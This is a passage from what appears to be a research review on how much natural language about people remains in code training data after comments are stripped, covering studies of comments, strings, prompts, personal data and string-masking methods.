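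When the test methods had comments, the models fine-tuned on commented code did far better than those fine-tuned on stripped code. CodeT5+ repaired 2.6 times as many methods, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.6 times as many. The models fine-tuned on stripped code also did better when the test methods had comments, presumably because they retained the ability to use comments from pretraining. DeepSeek-Coder, the larger model, gained 2.3 points and CodeT5+ only 0.5. GPT-4.1, a much larger model that the researchers didn't fine-tune, improved from 6.11% to 8.63% with comments.

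The scores are low partly because exact match is so strict. The researchers also used CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that takes the structure of code into account. On methods with comments, DeepSeek-Coder had a CodeBLEU score of 86.40% when fine-tuned on stripped code and 81.01% when fine-tuned on commented code. But exact match is the better guide here, because a faulty method usually looks a lot like its corrected version, so a model can get a high CodeBLEU score by changing almost nothing.

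### Comments that give away the repair

The main flaw in this experiment is that GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the corrected methods. Suppose a programmer had left the last step out of `days_overdue` and returned `late`, so that an invoice due in a week counted as minus seven days overdue. A comment based on the corrected function might be "Returns zero if the invoice is not due yet", which comes close to describing the repair. In one of the tests, a faulty method created a buffer but did not store it, and according to its comment, the method made sure a buffer was available. CodeT5+ fixed the method when it had been fine-tuned and tested with comments, but not when it had been fine-tuned and tested without them.

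The researchers chose this design to imitate code with ideal documentation, and acknowledge that nobody could use it in practice, because the corrected version doesn't exist yet. When they based the comments on the faulty methods instead, the benefit disappeared. CodeT5+ scored 2.92% after fine-tuning on stripped code and 2.67% after fine-tuning on commented code, both slightly worse than with no comments at all. The results for DeepSeek-Coder were similar. The test somewhat disadvantaged the models fine-tuned on commented code, because all their training comments had described correct code.

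Programmers' own comments can also contain information that the code lacks, because programmers often know what the code is supposed to do even when they get it wrong. The line `return sorted(list)` is correct if capital letters should come before lowercase ones and wrong if the program should ignore case, and the code doesn't show which was intended. In one example from the dataset, a programmer wrote in a comment that a method notified nearby devices of a change, but forgot to code that step.

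The comment in `days_overdue` about Ana wanting weekends counted is of this kind. A model checking the function would need the comment to know whether weekends count. It also says what a particular person wants, which is the kind of information a safety researcher might want to keep out of a model. Some human comments would therefore help as much as the generated ones did, but the experiment doesn't show how many. The gains of 6 to 8 points are probably close to the most that comments could add.

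The researchers estimated how much each comment influenced the models' successful repairs, and found that comments on how a method works had the most influence. CodeT5+ scored 9.80% when fine-tuned and tested with all five kinds of comments, about 6.2% without the comments on how a method works, and 3.26% with no comments. Comments on how a method works therefore provided a little over half of the gain. They are also the comments most likely to reveal the repair.

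### Completing code with programmers' own comments

*Enriching Source Code with Contextual Data for Code Completion Models* (van Dam, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023) found smaller benefits from comments that programmers had written for one another. The study used 174,500 files from 704 popular projects in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can state what type of value a variable holds. A model received the code up to some point in a line and had to write the rest.

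They made five versions of the files, with different kinds of comments left in. They fine-tuned UniXcoder and another small model, CodeGPT, on each version and tested them on the same version. They tested a third model, InCoder, without fine-tuning it. The table gives exact match for completed lines:

| Comments left in | UniXcoder | CodeGPT | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.32% | 63.39% | 33.26% |
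| Single-line comments | 65.84% | 62.85% | 32.30% |
| Documentation comments | 65.17% | 63.65% | 33.27% |
| All multi-line comments | 69.28% | 66.90% | 34.89% |
| All comments | 69.27% | 66.45% | 33.99% |

Keeping all the comments raised the scores of the two fine-tuned models, UniXcoder and CodeGPT, by 3 to 4 points and InCoder's by less than 1. The test had more than 150,000 lines, so these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but van Dam and colleagues call them small. Because they changed the comments in fine-tuning and testing together, the results for UniXcoder and CodeGPT don't show which of the two changes mattered.

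Documentation comments, the closest equivalent of docstrings, made almost no difference, even though they are a kind of multi-line comment. Van Dam and colleagues conclude that multi-line comments help because they contain ordinary English. But programmers also use them for license notices and disabled code. Many test files came from projects that also had files in the training set, so a fine-tuned model could have recognized the project from a familiar notice at the top of a file. That would help explain why InCoder, which was not fine-tuned, gained less.

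Type annotations, such as the `number` in `days: number`, are also meant to help readers, but all three models did better without them. With no comments in the files, deleting the annotations raised UniXcoder's score from 58.85% to 65.32%, CodeGPT's from 60.29% to 63.39% and InCoder's from 32.00% to 33.26%. Part of this could be because a line without annotations has less text to predict, but UniXcoder's score for predicting only the next token also rose, from 70.80% to 78.28%. Van Dam and colleagues suggest that the annotations take up space in the model's limited input that could have held more code.

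A small experiment on code summarization was inconclusive. In the bachelor's thesis *Analysing the Impact of Inline Comments for the Task of Code Captioning*, Bacevičius (2022) trained the code2seq model to describe Java methods, with and without the comments inside them. BLEU was 14.98 with comments and 15.35 without, a difference that could easily be chance. F1, which here measures how many words a description shares with the programmer's, was slightly higher with comments (0.461 compared with 0.442). The model trained with comments reached its best F1 after three passes through the data and then got worse, while the one trained without them was still improving after 40.

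### Removing, swapping and falsifying comments

Waheed and colleagues tried many more ways of altering comments in fine-tuning data. They collected English programming instructions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer them with code in ten languages, producing 120,000 examples. They made altered copies of this dataset and fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each copy. They ran 3,331 experiments in total, testing the models on general knowledge, mathematics and code.

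| Alteration | What the researchers changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deleted every comment | "Read input" disappears |
| Local swapping | Shuffled the comments within a program | "Read input" appears above the line that prints the result |
| Global swapping | Replaced each comment with one from anywhere in the dataset | "Queue for processing nodes" appears in a program that has no queue |
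| Obfuscation | Had GPT-4o-mini write false or absurd comments | A warning that the code may summon aliens |
| Enhancement | Had GPT-4o-mini write detailed documentation | A comment explains that the function removes vowels |
| Renaming | Replaced the names of variables, functions and classes with numbered labels | `char` becomes `var_4` |

They also changed the code itself, for example by deleting all the spaces and line breaks or rewriting programs as pseudocode. Nearly every change lowered the scores. Waheed and colleagues found that damage to the structure of code lowered them more than damage to its meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. They count changes to comments and names as damage to meaning.

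This finding suggests that comments matter less than layout, but the two groups are too mixed to show it clearly. Some of the structural alterations replaced the program with a flowchart or a numbered list of English sentences, and a model fine-tuned on those would get worse at writing code. The other group included datasets in which nonsense words replaced keywords such as `if`, leaving code that can't run. Waheed and colleagues published the separate results for comment removal only as bar charts without exact scores, so the exact drop in performance from removal alone is unknown.

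False comments did surprisingly little harm. Waheed and colleagues regrouped the alterations by how easily a person could read the result. The least readable group, which included false and swapped comments, often did at least as well as the middle group, which included comment removal, renaming and the deletion of spaces. The researchers think the models learned from regular patterns in the code that survived even when the comments were nonsense.

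Every program, including those with no comments or meaningful names, came with an English instruction describing what it should do, so these results don't show that a model can do without English.

The small models often failed to produce code that ran, so Waheed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the code-writing answers from 1 to 10. Tests would have been a stricter measure, and comments in the answers might have influenced the grades.

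### Correct, wrong and unrelated comments

Comments could help a model write code because of what they contain, or simply because they put some English before the code. The experiments in *Talking to Itself While Coding* separate the two explanations. The researchers had three strong models solve programming-contest problems, starting each answer with a block of comments. They then placed only those comments at the start of a weaker model's answer and had the weaker model finish it.

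The borrowed comments raised the pass@1 of four weaker models by an average of 14.0 points. On problems that the strong model had solved correctly, the gain was 17.2 points. The researchers then altered the comments on those problems. The table shows pass@1 with comments from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Weaker model | No borrowed comments | Correct comments | Correct comments, lines shuffled | Comments with one error | Comments for another problem |
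|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 67.4% | 48.2% | 19.6% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 26.3% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 45.4% | 28.4% | 8.5% |

A single error in the comments, such as the wrong algorithm or one wrong step, returned each model to roughly its unaided score. The altered comments had the same length and tone as the originals, so the gain must have come from the originals' content. This comparison is better evidence than the one with comments from failed solutions, because it uses the same problems throughout.

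Shuffling the comment lines preserved about two-thirds of the average gain, so each line seems to work mostly as a separate hint rather than as a step in an argument. Rewording or shortening the comments made little difference unless it removed specific information about the task.

Comments written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8 points on average, while random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9. The models apparently followed the irrelevant comments. Most of the drop was on easy problems, which the models could often have solved without help.

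The researchers repeated the experiment on 191 tasks from real C# and Java projects, using comments from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The effects were weaker but generally in the same direction. Across the four models, correct comments turned 41 failures on the Java tasks into successes and 16 successes into failures. Comments written for a different task turned 18 failures into successes and 65 successes into failures.

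Human-written comments in ordinary programs probably help much less than 17.2 points, because they seldom contain a stronger programmer's main idea for a solution. The content that helped here was also almost entirely technical, such as which algorithm to use and which special cases to check. To use it, a model has to understand English but needs to know almost nothing about people.

False comments can be subtler than a description of the wrong algorithm. For *CodeCrash* (2025), researchers added comments to variable assignments, loops, return statements and other parts of programs. One template describes a variable as existing only for debugging, regardless of what it does. Waheed and colleagues summarize the results as showing that small corruptions of code can significantly reduce models' ability to reason about it. Engineers therefore have a reason to delete unreliable comments from a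 model's input, even if false comments do little harm in fine-tuning data.

### Comments that models write for themselves

A model might also benefit from writing its own comments. *Talking to Itself While Coding* tested nine different instructions about comments on 14 models, including the four weaker ones. Only one of those four, Qwen3-8B, improved significantly under any instruction. It gained 4.4 points when told to write long comments before each major step, about a quarter of what it gained from borrowed comments.

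The same instruction often had opposite effects on different models. An instruction to describe what each block of code does raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 69.1% to 74.3% but lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 45.3% to 32.6%. Having a model write a separate plan first and then read it while coding didn't help significantly. A model can easily write more comments, but they won't reliably contain a correct solution if it hasn't found one.

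An instruction to write no comments at all is the closest of these tests to stripping. It made no significant difference to ten of the 14 models. The other four did worse:

| Model | Usual instructions | No comments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 58.2% |

The three largest losses were in models that normally start their answers with a block of comments, which they probably use to work out a solution before writing the code. A model trained on stripped code would never have learned to do this, so it might not have the same sudden loss.

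### How models represent comments internally

*Inside Out* trained classifiers to detect comments from a model's internal activity, using one classifier for each of the model's 64 layers. Each classifier learned to tell Java files from copies with the comments removed. With only 15 pairs of files, the median accuracy across layers was above 90% for all three Qwen2.5 models. This shows that the models represent comments distinctly, which is unsurprising, since comments have their own markers and look very different from code.

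To suppress or strengthen the comment signal, the researchers changed the activity directly. If **e** is the list of numbers that describes a layer's activity, the classifier estimates the probability that the file has comments as

P(**e**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **e** + b))),

where **w** and b are values learned in training. Moving **e** in the direction of **w** raises the probability, and moving it the other way lowers it. The researchers moved it just far enough to reach 99% or 1%, in the layers where the classifier was reasonably accurate. In effect, they made the model's activity look as if it had read comments when it hadn't, or the reverse.

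They report that this changed performance by between −90% and +67%. Both extremes are less impressive than they sound. The 67% improvement came from translating Java to Python, where the general-purpose model's correct programs rose from three to five out of 12.

The 90% drop was in code refinement, the task of revising code in response to a reviewer's request. When the researchers suppressed the signal for multi-line comments, the reasoning model's BLEU score fell from 70.57 to 6.90. But when they trimmed irrelevant text before and after the code, the same suppression raised the score from 72.44 to 82.23. The model had apparently written equally good code but surrounded it with a lot of other text.

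Strengthening the same signal in uncommented code caused almost the same drop in the untrimmed score, from 59.82 to 7.44. If pushing the activity in either direction has the same effect, the cause may be the disturbance itself and have little to do with comments. The researchers could have checked this by pushing the activity in random directions, but they considered that unnecessary.

Their simpler comparison, with and without comments in the input, is more useful. Deleting the comments lowered the number of exactly correct code completions by three, six and seven out of 281 for the three models, which is consistent with the small benefit that van Dam and colleagues found. In translation to Python, one model produced two fewer correct programs out of 43 without the comments, and the other two produced one and three more.

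Other language in the code may matter more than comments. *Inside Out* cites work by Nikiema and colleagues, who disguised parts of programs and had models describe them or restore the original code. The models relied heavily on descriptive names and readable literals, while including comments made no significant difference. Stripping comments and docstrings leaves those names and literals in place.

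## Natural language left in strings, log messages and error messages

Programmers write a lot of text for users and customers, and stripping doesn't remove it because the program needs it. Button labels, warnings about mistyped dates and emails about late payments all stay in the corpus.

### Eight kinds of text that survive

| Kind of text | Invented example | What it shows about people |
|---|---|---|
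| Error message | "The due date is before the invoice date. Did you swap them?" | People mix up similar boxes on a form |
| Log message | "Customer %s opened the payment page 4 times without paying" | People hesitate before they pay |
| Interface text | "Remind me tomorrow" | People put things off and like to have the option |
| Help text | "--preview: show who would get an email without sending any" | People want to check before doing something they can't undo |
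| Email or web template | "We are sorry for your loss. You do not need to do anything." | How an institution speaks to the bereaved |
| Test data | "Siobhán O'Neill-Garcia, born 29 February 1948" | Names can have accents, apostrophes and hyphens |
| Translation file | "Zahlen Sie bitte bis Freitag" (German for "Please pay by Friday") | German companies often address customers with the formal "you" |
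| Prompt for a language model | "Stay calm if the customer insults you, and never threaten legal action." | Customers get angry, and companies limit how staff may respond |

Log messages probably contain the least information about people. A log statement combines fixed text with values the program fills in when it runs, so the source code contains the sentence about hesitating over a payment but not the customer's name. *Data-Driven Approach for Log Instruction Quality Assessment* (2022) notes that the fixed text shares properties with general English and that its words usually indicate how serious an event was. For example, messages about errors often contain "failure" or "exit".

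Log and error messages are mainly about machines, and many are terse. *Are They All Good?* (2023), a study of how readable programmers expect log messages to be, cites earlier work showing that developers of C and C++ programs often improved these messages only as an afterthought. The research reviewed in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) covers topics such as duplicate log statements, configuration and repair. Nobody seems to have counted how many log messages mention a person.

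Error messages vary more. "Expected 3 arguments, got 2" is for a programmer and contains almost nothing about people. The message about swapped dates is for a customer or a clerk, and to write it, the programmer had to guess what that person was trying to do and how it went wrong. More words don't always help the reader, though. *An Empirical Study of Software Exceptions in the Field using Search Logs* (2020) found that people who searched the web for wordier error messages could still have less success finding an answer.

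Whether help text survives stripping can depend on where the programmer put it. With Python's standard argparse library, a programmer describes each command-line option in an ordinary string, which stripping keeps. Click, another popular library, can print a function's docstring as the help text, and stripping deletes the docstring.

The text of a web page usually sits between HTML tags, not in comments or string literals, so even a perfect comment stripper leaves it in place. StarCoder's training data contains a good deal of this text, partly because of a quality filter. To reduce layout code and links, Li and colleagues kept an HTML file only if visible text made up at least 20% of it. The filter reduced the HTML from 147 gigabytes to 29, of which at least about 6 must be visible text.

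Li and colleagues' filter for JSON, a data format that programmers often use for translations, also favored natural language. It kept files of 50 to 5,000 characters in which more than half the characters were letters, so it would keep a short list of translated button labels but remove a table of measurements. The filter removed 98% of the JSON by volume, including any long translation files, and the remainder was given very little weight in training.

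Test data can say more about people than its short strings suggest, because a test also states what should happen to the people in it:

```python
def test_no_reminder_after_a_death():
    widow = Customer("Ruth Okafor", relation="wife of account holder")
    close_account("Ben Okafor", reason="died", reported_by=widow)
    assert letters_sent_to(widow) == ["Condolences", "Account closed"]
```

Stripping leaves this test unchanged because it has no comments or docstrings. Ruth and Ben are invented, and none of the six strings is a sentence, but the test still shows that a wife may report her husband's death, and that a company should then express sympathy and not ask her for money in the same week's mail.

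### Prompts written for language models

Many programs now contain prompts, which are instructions to a language model written in ordinary language. Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *PromptSet*, collected more than 61,000 different prompts from open-source Python programs. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, used similar methods but put more work into reconstructing complete prompts. They searched GitHub for Python files that call a model in either of two common ways, traced the text back through the code, and found 57,640 prompts after removing duplicates.

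They had a language model label each prompt by subject, and could identify one for 57% of the prompts. In a manual check of 100 prompts, about 91% of the subject labels were right. Education was the most common subject, with 4,182 prompts, followed by software development with 3,863. Several others are directly about people's lives:

| Subject | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Healthcare and medicine | 2,485 |
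| Human resources | 1,607 |
| Personal development | 1,281 |
| Customer support | 898 |
| Religion and spirituality | 220 |

Prompts contain about seven instructions on average. The most common technique by far is giving the model a role, such as a tutor or an assistant. About 31% of prompts also tell the model what not to do, for example "don't make the answers too long". The most frequently copied prompt, which appeared 580 times before Basmov and colleagues removed the duplicates, tells the model to say so when the supplied text doesn't contain an answer.

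Other prompts contain more about human relationships. One instructs the model to play "the confident, suggestive, independent girl Sophia" and never hint that it is an AI. It describes what some users want from a companion and tells the model to deceive them. A safety researcher who worries about manipulation would have more reason to remove this prompt from a corpus than to remove most comments.

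*Prompting in the Wild* (2024) reports that many entries in PromptSet are fragments of prompts, some only a few words long, because developers often keep the instructions and examples in separate strings and join them before sending them to the model. A training corpus still contains all the pieces, though sometimes in different files.

GitHub must contain many more prompts than either collection, since both cover only Python, and Basmov and colleagues looked for only two kinds of call. StarCoder's code dates from 2022 or earlier, before most programmers had any reason to write prompts. Newer corpora presumably contain far more of them, so measurements of string text in older code will miss much of this prompt text.

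### How much text is in strings

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many of the characters in code are inside string literals, or how many of those are prose. The most useful substitute comes from *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning*, which covers 14,436 projects. The paper splits comments and strings into words at the spaces, and measures how much the corpus shrinks after masking the comments and then the strings. The counts leave out spaces and line breaks.

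| Text in the corpus | Tokens | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Code, strings and comments | 1,807 million | 11.36 million |
| Code and strings | 1,238 million | 10.75 million |
| Code only | 1,133 million | 9.50 million |

Masking the comments removed 569 million tokens, or 31% of the total. Masking the strings removed another 105 million, or 8.5% of what remained. Comments in this corpus therefore had about five times as many tokens as strings did, and masking them removed most of the text that could be prose.

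The count for strings is somewhat too low. Each placeholder counts as a token, so replacing a one-word string doesn't change the total. The researchers had also removed files with many non-English words, including some translation files. A bracket counts as much as a word here, so strings probably take up more than 8.5% of the characters.

Song and colleagues' figures imply roughly 53 billion characters of comments in StarCoder's ten main languages. Applying the same ratio of strings to comments gives a very rough estimate of about 10 billion characters of string text. This assumes that words in strings are about as long as words in comments and that other programming languages have a similar balance of strings to comments. Either assumption could be far off.

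Masking strings removed 1.25 million distinct words from the vocabulary, about twice as many as masking comments, although strings had less than a fifth as many tokens. Part of this difference arises because comments were masked first, so a word that occurred in both comments and strings, but nowhere in the code, was counted as removed only once strings were masked too.

Strings seem to be unusually varied, and not only because they contain long numbers or compound names. When the researchers split those into parts first, masking comments cut the vocabulary by 17%, and masking strings cut it by a further 33% of the original. *On the Lexical Distinguishability of Source Code* (2015) reports a similar pattern in the smallest sets of words that distinguish one piece of code from all others. String literals were among the most common members of these sets, probably because they are often rare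 or unique. The paper says that they can contain error messages, network addresses, names, "pretty much anything".

### How much of it is prose

Many strings contain something other than ordinary language, such as file paths, web addresses, date formats, color codes or database queries. *Studying the Characteristics of SQL-related Development Tasks* (2023) counted the queries in the string literals of 20 Apache Software Foundation projects and found an average of 722 per project, with 6,010 in one project, Hive. The study covered only projects that used databases, so these numbers are higher than in ordinary code, but they show that a program's strings can contain a lot of code in another language.

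Even a database query can mention people. `SELECT email FROM customers WHERE deceased = 0` specifies which customers a company should write to, but it contains no English sentence, so a count of prose would exclude it.

Measuring this directly wouldn't be difficult. Buzatu located every string in 3.35 million Java files, so adding up their lengths would have given the share of characters in strings. To separate prose from the rest, a researcher could use a test from Basmov and colleagues, who kept an English prompt only if a grammar parser found a verb in it. The test would miss short labels such as "Next of kin" and accept some text that isn't prose, but it would give a first estimate.

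### The languages of string text

What Buzatu did measure was which human language the text was in. By this measure, strings are exactly as English as comments:

| Part of the code | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 92.4% | 3.0% |
| String literals | 92.4% | 1.3% |
| Identifiers | 97.8% | Under 0.1% |

The 92.4% counted as English can include strings that aren't prose, such as "name". Language-detection software also tends to be inaccurate on short text, which may be why Galician, a language with a few million speakers, came out ahead of French and Spanish in the comments.

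Non-English text is becoming more common in code on GitHub. In *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026) sampled 48,125 code changes from GitHub, 385 for each month from January 2015 to May 2025. They chose changes that added at least one new file, because new files usually contain whole functions with their comments and strings. Over that period, the share of files with non-English string literals rose from 3.2% to 9.6%, and the share with non-English comments rose from 3.6% to 11.9%.

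In a second sample, with equal numbers of projects in five programming languages, about 13% of Python, Java and JavaScript files had non-English strings in 2025, compared with 7% of TypeScript files. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that Java's share is high partly because Android app developers often put translated text directly in the code.

They also examined a small random sample of Chinese and Russian projects. Of the Chinese projects, 60% had Chinese in the code itself, mainly in strings, and only 40% had Chinese comments. Of the Russian projects, 28% had Russian in the code and 40% had Russian comments. Some Chinese programmers apparently write their comments in English, or write none, but write messages to users in Chinese. Stripping the comments from such a project would remove very little Chinese. A search of a stripped corpus for language about people would therefore have to cover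 more than English, because a list of English words like "widow" or "sorry" would miss a growing part of that language.

### Personal data

Researchers have measured personal data in code much more carefully than prose, because a model that repeats someone's email address or password creates an obvious legal problem. The SantaCoder scan by Ben Allal and colleagues for email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys gave these full counts:

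| Language | Files scanned | Files with a match | Share | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15,148,604 | 1,224,632 | 8.1% | 3,255,053 |
| Java | 25,124,914 | 1,588,453 | 6.3% | 2,757,169 |
| JavaScript | 23,670,848 | 835,198 | 3.5% | 2,468,183 |

The JavaScript figure may be low because those files had already been through other filters. The typical affected file had a single match, but one in a thousand affected Python files had 135 or more. Some files were essentially lists of email addresses. On a hand-checked sample, the scan found more than 90% of the email addresses but only about half the keys.

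The scan covered whole files, including their comments, so it doesn't measure how much personal data would remain after stripping. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes the usual pattern, in which developers' names and email addresses appear in comments and passwords and keys appear in the code. Data that Li and colleagues collected for StarCoder partly supports this. They paid 1,399 people to mark personal data in 12,000 short pieces of code and to note whether each name, username or email address was part of a license notice, a made-up example, or neither.

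| Type | In license notices | Made-up examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 |
| Email addresses | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 |
| Usernames | 503 | 328 | 780 |

License notices in source files are nearly always comments, so stripping would remove at least half of the names in this sample and about a third of the email addresses. It would probably remove more, since programmers also sign other comments. But the sample isn't representative, because Li and colleagues picked more than half of the pieces with tools that search for email addresses, IP addresses and keys.

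Developers who scan for personal data remove only the kinds they look for. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) compares two versions of Dolma, the training data for the open model OLMo. The older version's code came from The Stack, and the newer version's came from StarCoder's cleaned data. The newer version had 91% fewer pieces of code with email addresses and 65% fewer with keys. It had 16% more with phone numbers, though it was only 4% larger overall. Rabin and colleagues note that StarCoder's developers don't mention filtering phone numbers.

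Some personal details seem to be uncommon in code. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) leaves gender, education and social media accounts out of its categories because they rarely appear in code corpora. This finding concerns facts about particular people, and code can still contain many general references to gender or education, such as the options on a registration form.

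A count of personal data is therefore a poor guide for the safety aim, because it includes irrelevant text and misses relevant text. A secret key counts as a match, but a model can't learn anything from it about how people think. The overdue-payment email includes an offer to work something out if money is tight. This offer doesn't count because it identifies nobody, yet it describes a common human difficulty and a considerate response to it.

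### Identifiers

Identifiers are also made of words, and they would remain even if every string were blank. In the test about Ruth and Ben, a reader could still work out most of the story from `test_no_reminder_after_a_death`, `widow`, `reported_by` and `letters_sent_to`. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* cites an estimate that identifiers make up about 70% of source code, and 84% of the distinct words in its corpus remained after the researchers masked comments and strings. Identifiers are also more uniformly English than any other text in code. Bhuiyan and colleagues found non-English identifiers in only 0.28% of files in 2025, while nearly a tenth of files had non-English strings. Tools that remove personal data are supposed to leave identifiers alone. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to remove personal data from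 1.2 million lines of code, and counted replacing a variable's name as a mistake because it can break the program. This rule makes sense for privacy, since `widow` doesn't identify anyone, but a model can still learn from the word that some customers have lost a husband. Identifiers mostly lack tone, however. A programmer can name a function `send_condolences`, but the words that a grieving customer will read have to be in a string or a template.

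## Masking or deleting string text

Deleting strings as well as comments would remove the customer emails and error messages that stripping leaves behind. But unlike comments, strings affect how a program runs, so emptying one can break the program or change what it does without causing an error.

| Use of the string | Example | Effect of emptying it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary key | `customer["email"]` | The program looks for an entry that doesn't exist |
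| Database query | `"SELECT email FROM customers"` | The program gets no addresses |
| File path | `open("letters/reminder.txt")` | The program can't find the file |
| Search pattern | `re.match("INV-[0-9]+", code)` | Every invoice code counts as valid, because an empty pattern matches anything |
| Format template | `"%d days late" % days` | Python stops with an error, because the number has nowhere to go |
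| Expected test output | `assert greeting == "Dear Ruth"` | The test fails although the code is right |

Deleting a string along with its quotation marks would often leave invalid code, such as `customer[]`, so researchers usually mask strings instead, replacing the text with a placeholder. The masked files don't have to run, since they are only training data. But a model learns from them how the parts of a program relate, and careless masking changes those relations.

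### One placeholder for every string

Suppose the billing program chooses a letter by the customer's status:

```python
letters = {"late": send_reminder, "deceased": send_condolences}
letters[customer.status](customer)
```

With the same placeholder for every string, this becomes:

```python
letters = {"TEXT": send_reminder, "TEXT": send_condolences}
letters[customer.status](customer)
```

Python keeps only the last value for a repeated key, so the dictionary now has a single entry, `send_condolences`. If the masking also changed the line that sets a customer's status to "late", the program will send condolences to everyone with an overdue bill. The file still parses, and no error appears. If the status comes from a database, which the masking didn't touch, the lookup fails instead.

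The same thing happens in real training data. A masked Java file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, calls `Names.named` with only a placeholder as its argument. The original string labeled one of the program's components, and masking gives all such labels the same text.

This method removes every sentence in the strings and leaves only the identifiers. For some purposes, losing the differences between strings is an advantage. *STRIDE* (2024) describes a tool that works out the types of variables in decompiled programs by finding similar code. In two of its datasets, the same token had already replaced every string, so code that differs only in its strings counts as a match.

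A milder version empties only long strings. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, removes comments from its code-completion data and empties strings of more than 15 characters. Length is a poor guide to whether a string contains language about people. In the earlier test about Ruth and Ben Okafor, this rule would empty "wife of account holder" and keep the other five strings, including "died" and "Condolences". The rule would also empty most database queries.

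Rules for emptying strings are easy to overlook. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* tried to match the setup of an earlier study and assumed that the study had kept all its strings. The team discovered late in their work that the study had emptied strings longer than 15 characters without documenting this.

### Numbered placeholders

If "late" becomes `"TEXT_1"` and "deceased" becomes `"TEXT_2"` everywhere, the dictionary keeps both entries. Tufano, Watson and colleagues used this approach for the Java bug-fixing dataset mentioned earlier, in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild* (2018). They extracted about 2.3 million pairs of faulty and corrected methods from 787,178 bug-fixing commits. In each pair, their software replaced the strings with `STRING_1`, `STRING_2` and so on, in order of appearance, and treated numbers and identifiers the same way.

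A repeated string got the same number each time, and the corrected method reused the numbers from the faulty one. A table linked each placeholder to its original text, so a program could turn the model's output back into ordinary Java.

The table covers only what was in the faulty method. If a repair needs a new error message, the model can produce a new placeholder, but the table has no text to replace it with. Tufano and colleagues give the example of a method that should return the smallest number in a list. The repair needed the number 1 and a method called `min`, neither of which was in the faulty version. They could still use the example because they had left very common names and values unmasked. They chose these by counting words in 300,000 pairs and picking 272 by hand from the most frequent 0.005%. The masked code then had a vocabulary of only about 430 words.

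The researchers behind *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* later went back to the original commits and extracted the unmasked code.

Numbering restarted with each pair, which is harmless for a model that repairs one method at a time. A whole project would need one table shared by all its files, or a status set in one file wouldn't match the dictionary key in another. Even a shared table doesn't help code that looks inside a string, for example to check whether a file name ends in ".pdf", or code that compares a string with text from outside the project.

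Numbered placeholders work best when the model's input already contains the text of the strings. *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (2017) describes replacing quoted strings in programming requests with numbered placeholders, then restoring the text after the model has written the code. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge through Task Augmentation for Front-End JavaScript Code Generation*, did much the same at Alibaba, where their data rules required every string in the code to appear in the code's description.

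One of their examples displays a congratulation if a customer is lucky and a regretful message if not. With numbered placeholders, it becomes `isLucky ? 'TEXT_1' : 'TEXT_2'`. Using the same placeholder for both messages would make the outcomes identical and the condition pointless. When a message contained a variable, such as a price, they masked the text on each side of it separately.

Masking the strings removed the need to interpret messages, but the task still depended heavily on human language because the model needed the meanings of variable names. Exact match rose from 20.4% to 33.2% when training also included a table of 15,525 names with descriptions.

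### Keeping the most common strings

Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *IntelliCode Compose*, masked strings to protect privacy. They didn't want IntelliCode Compose, a Microsoft tool that completes lines of code, to suggest secrets that programmers had left in public projects. They show another company's tool suggesting part of a hash value from its training data. The survey *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) also gives privacy as a reason for masking strings and numbers.

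One code-completion project replaced comments, docstrings, most strings and less common numbers with placeholders. For each language, it kept the 200 most common strings, such as "POST", "en" and "default". These made up 18% of the strings in Python, 13% in C#, and 20% in JavaScript and TypeScript. It also kept the 50 most common numbers, which made up 58% to 70% of all numbers across the languages. When the model suggests a placeholder, the editor shows an empty string for the programmer to fill in.

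*Long-Range Modeling of Source Code Files with eWASH* (Clement, Lu and colleagues, 2021) and *IRCoCo* (2024), a method for training code-completion models, used similar rules. Both kept 200 strings and 30 numbers.

Removing rare strings is a fairly good way to filter out prose, because most sentences are rare. It would remove the string offering to work something out if money is tight. But it also removes most technical strings, including unusual column names, file paths and queries, and it could leave in a short word about people if that word is common enough.

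IntelliCode Compose is probably the closest thing to a working code generator trained on code with almost no prose. Its model was trained from scratch on 1.2 billion lines of code from 52,000 projects, with no earlier training on ordinary English. About 93% of its Python suggestions were syntactically correct, and programmers in an internal trial accepted 10% of the suggestions shown. A model trained this way can evidently be useful, though completing a line is much easier than writing a program from a description. The identifiers in the training code also still contained many English words. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues report no version trained on unmasked strings, so it is unknown how much masking hurt performance, if at all.

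### Choosing strings by use or content

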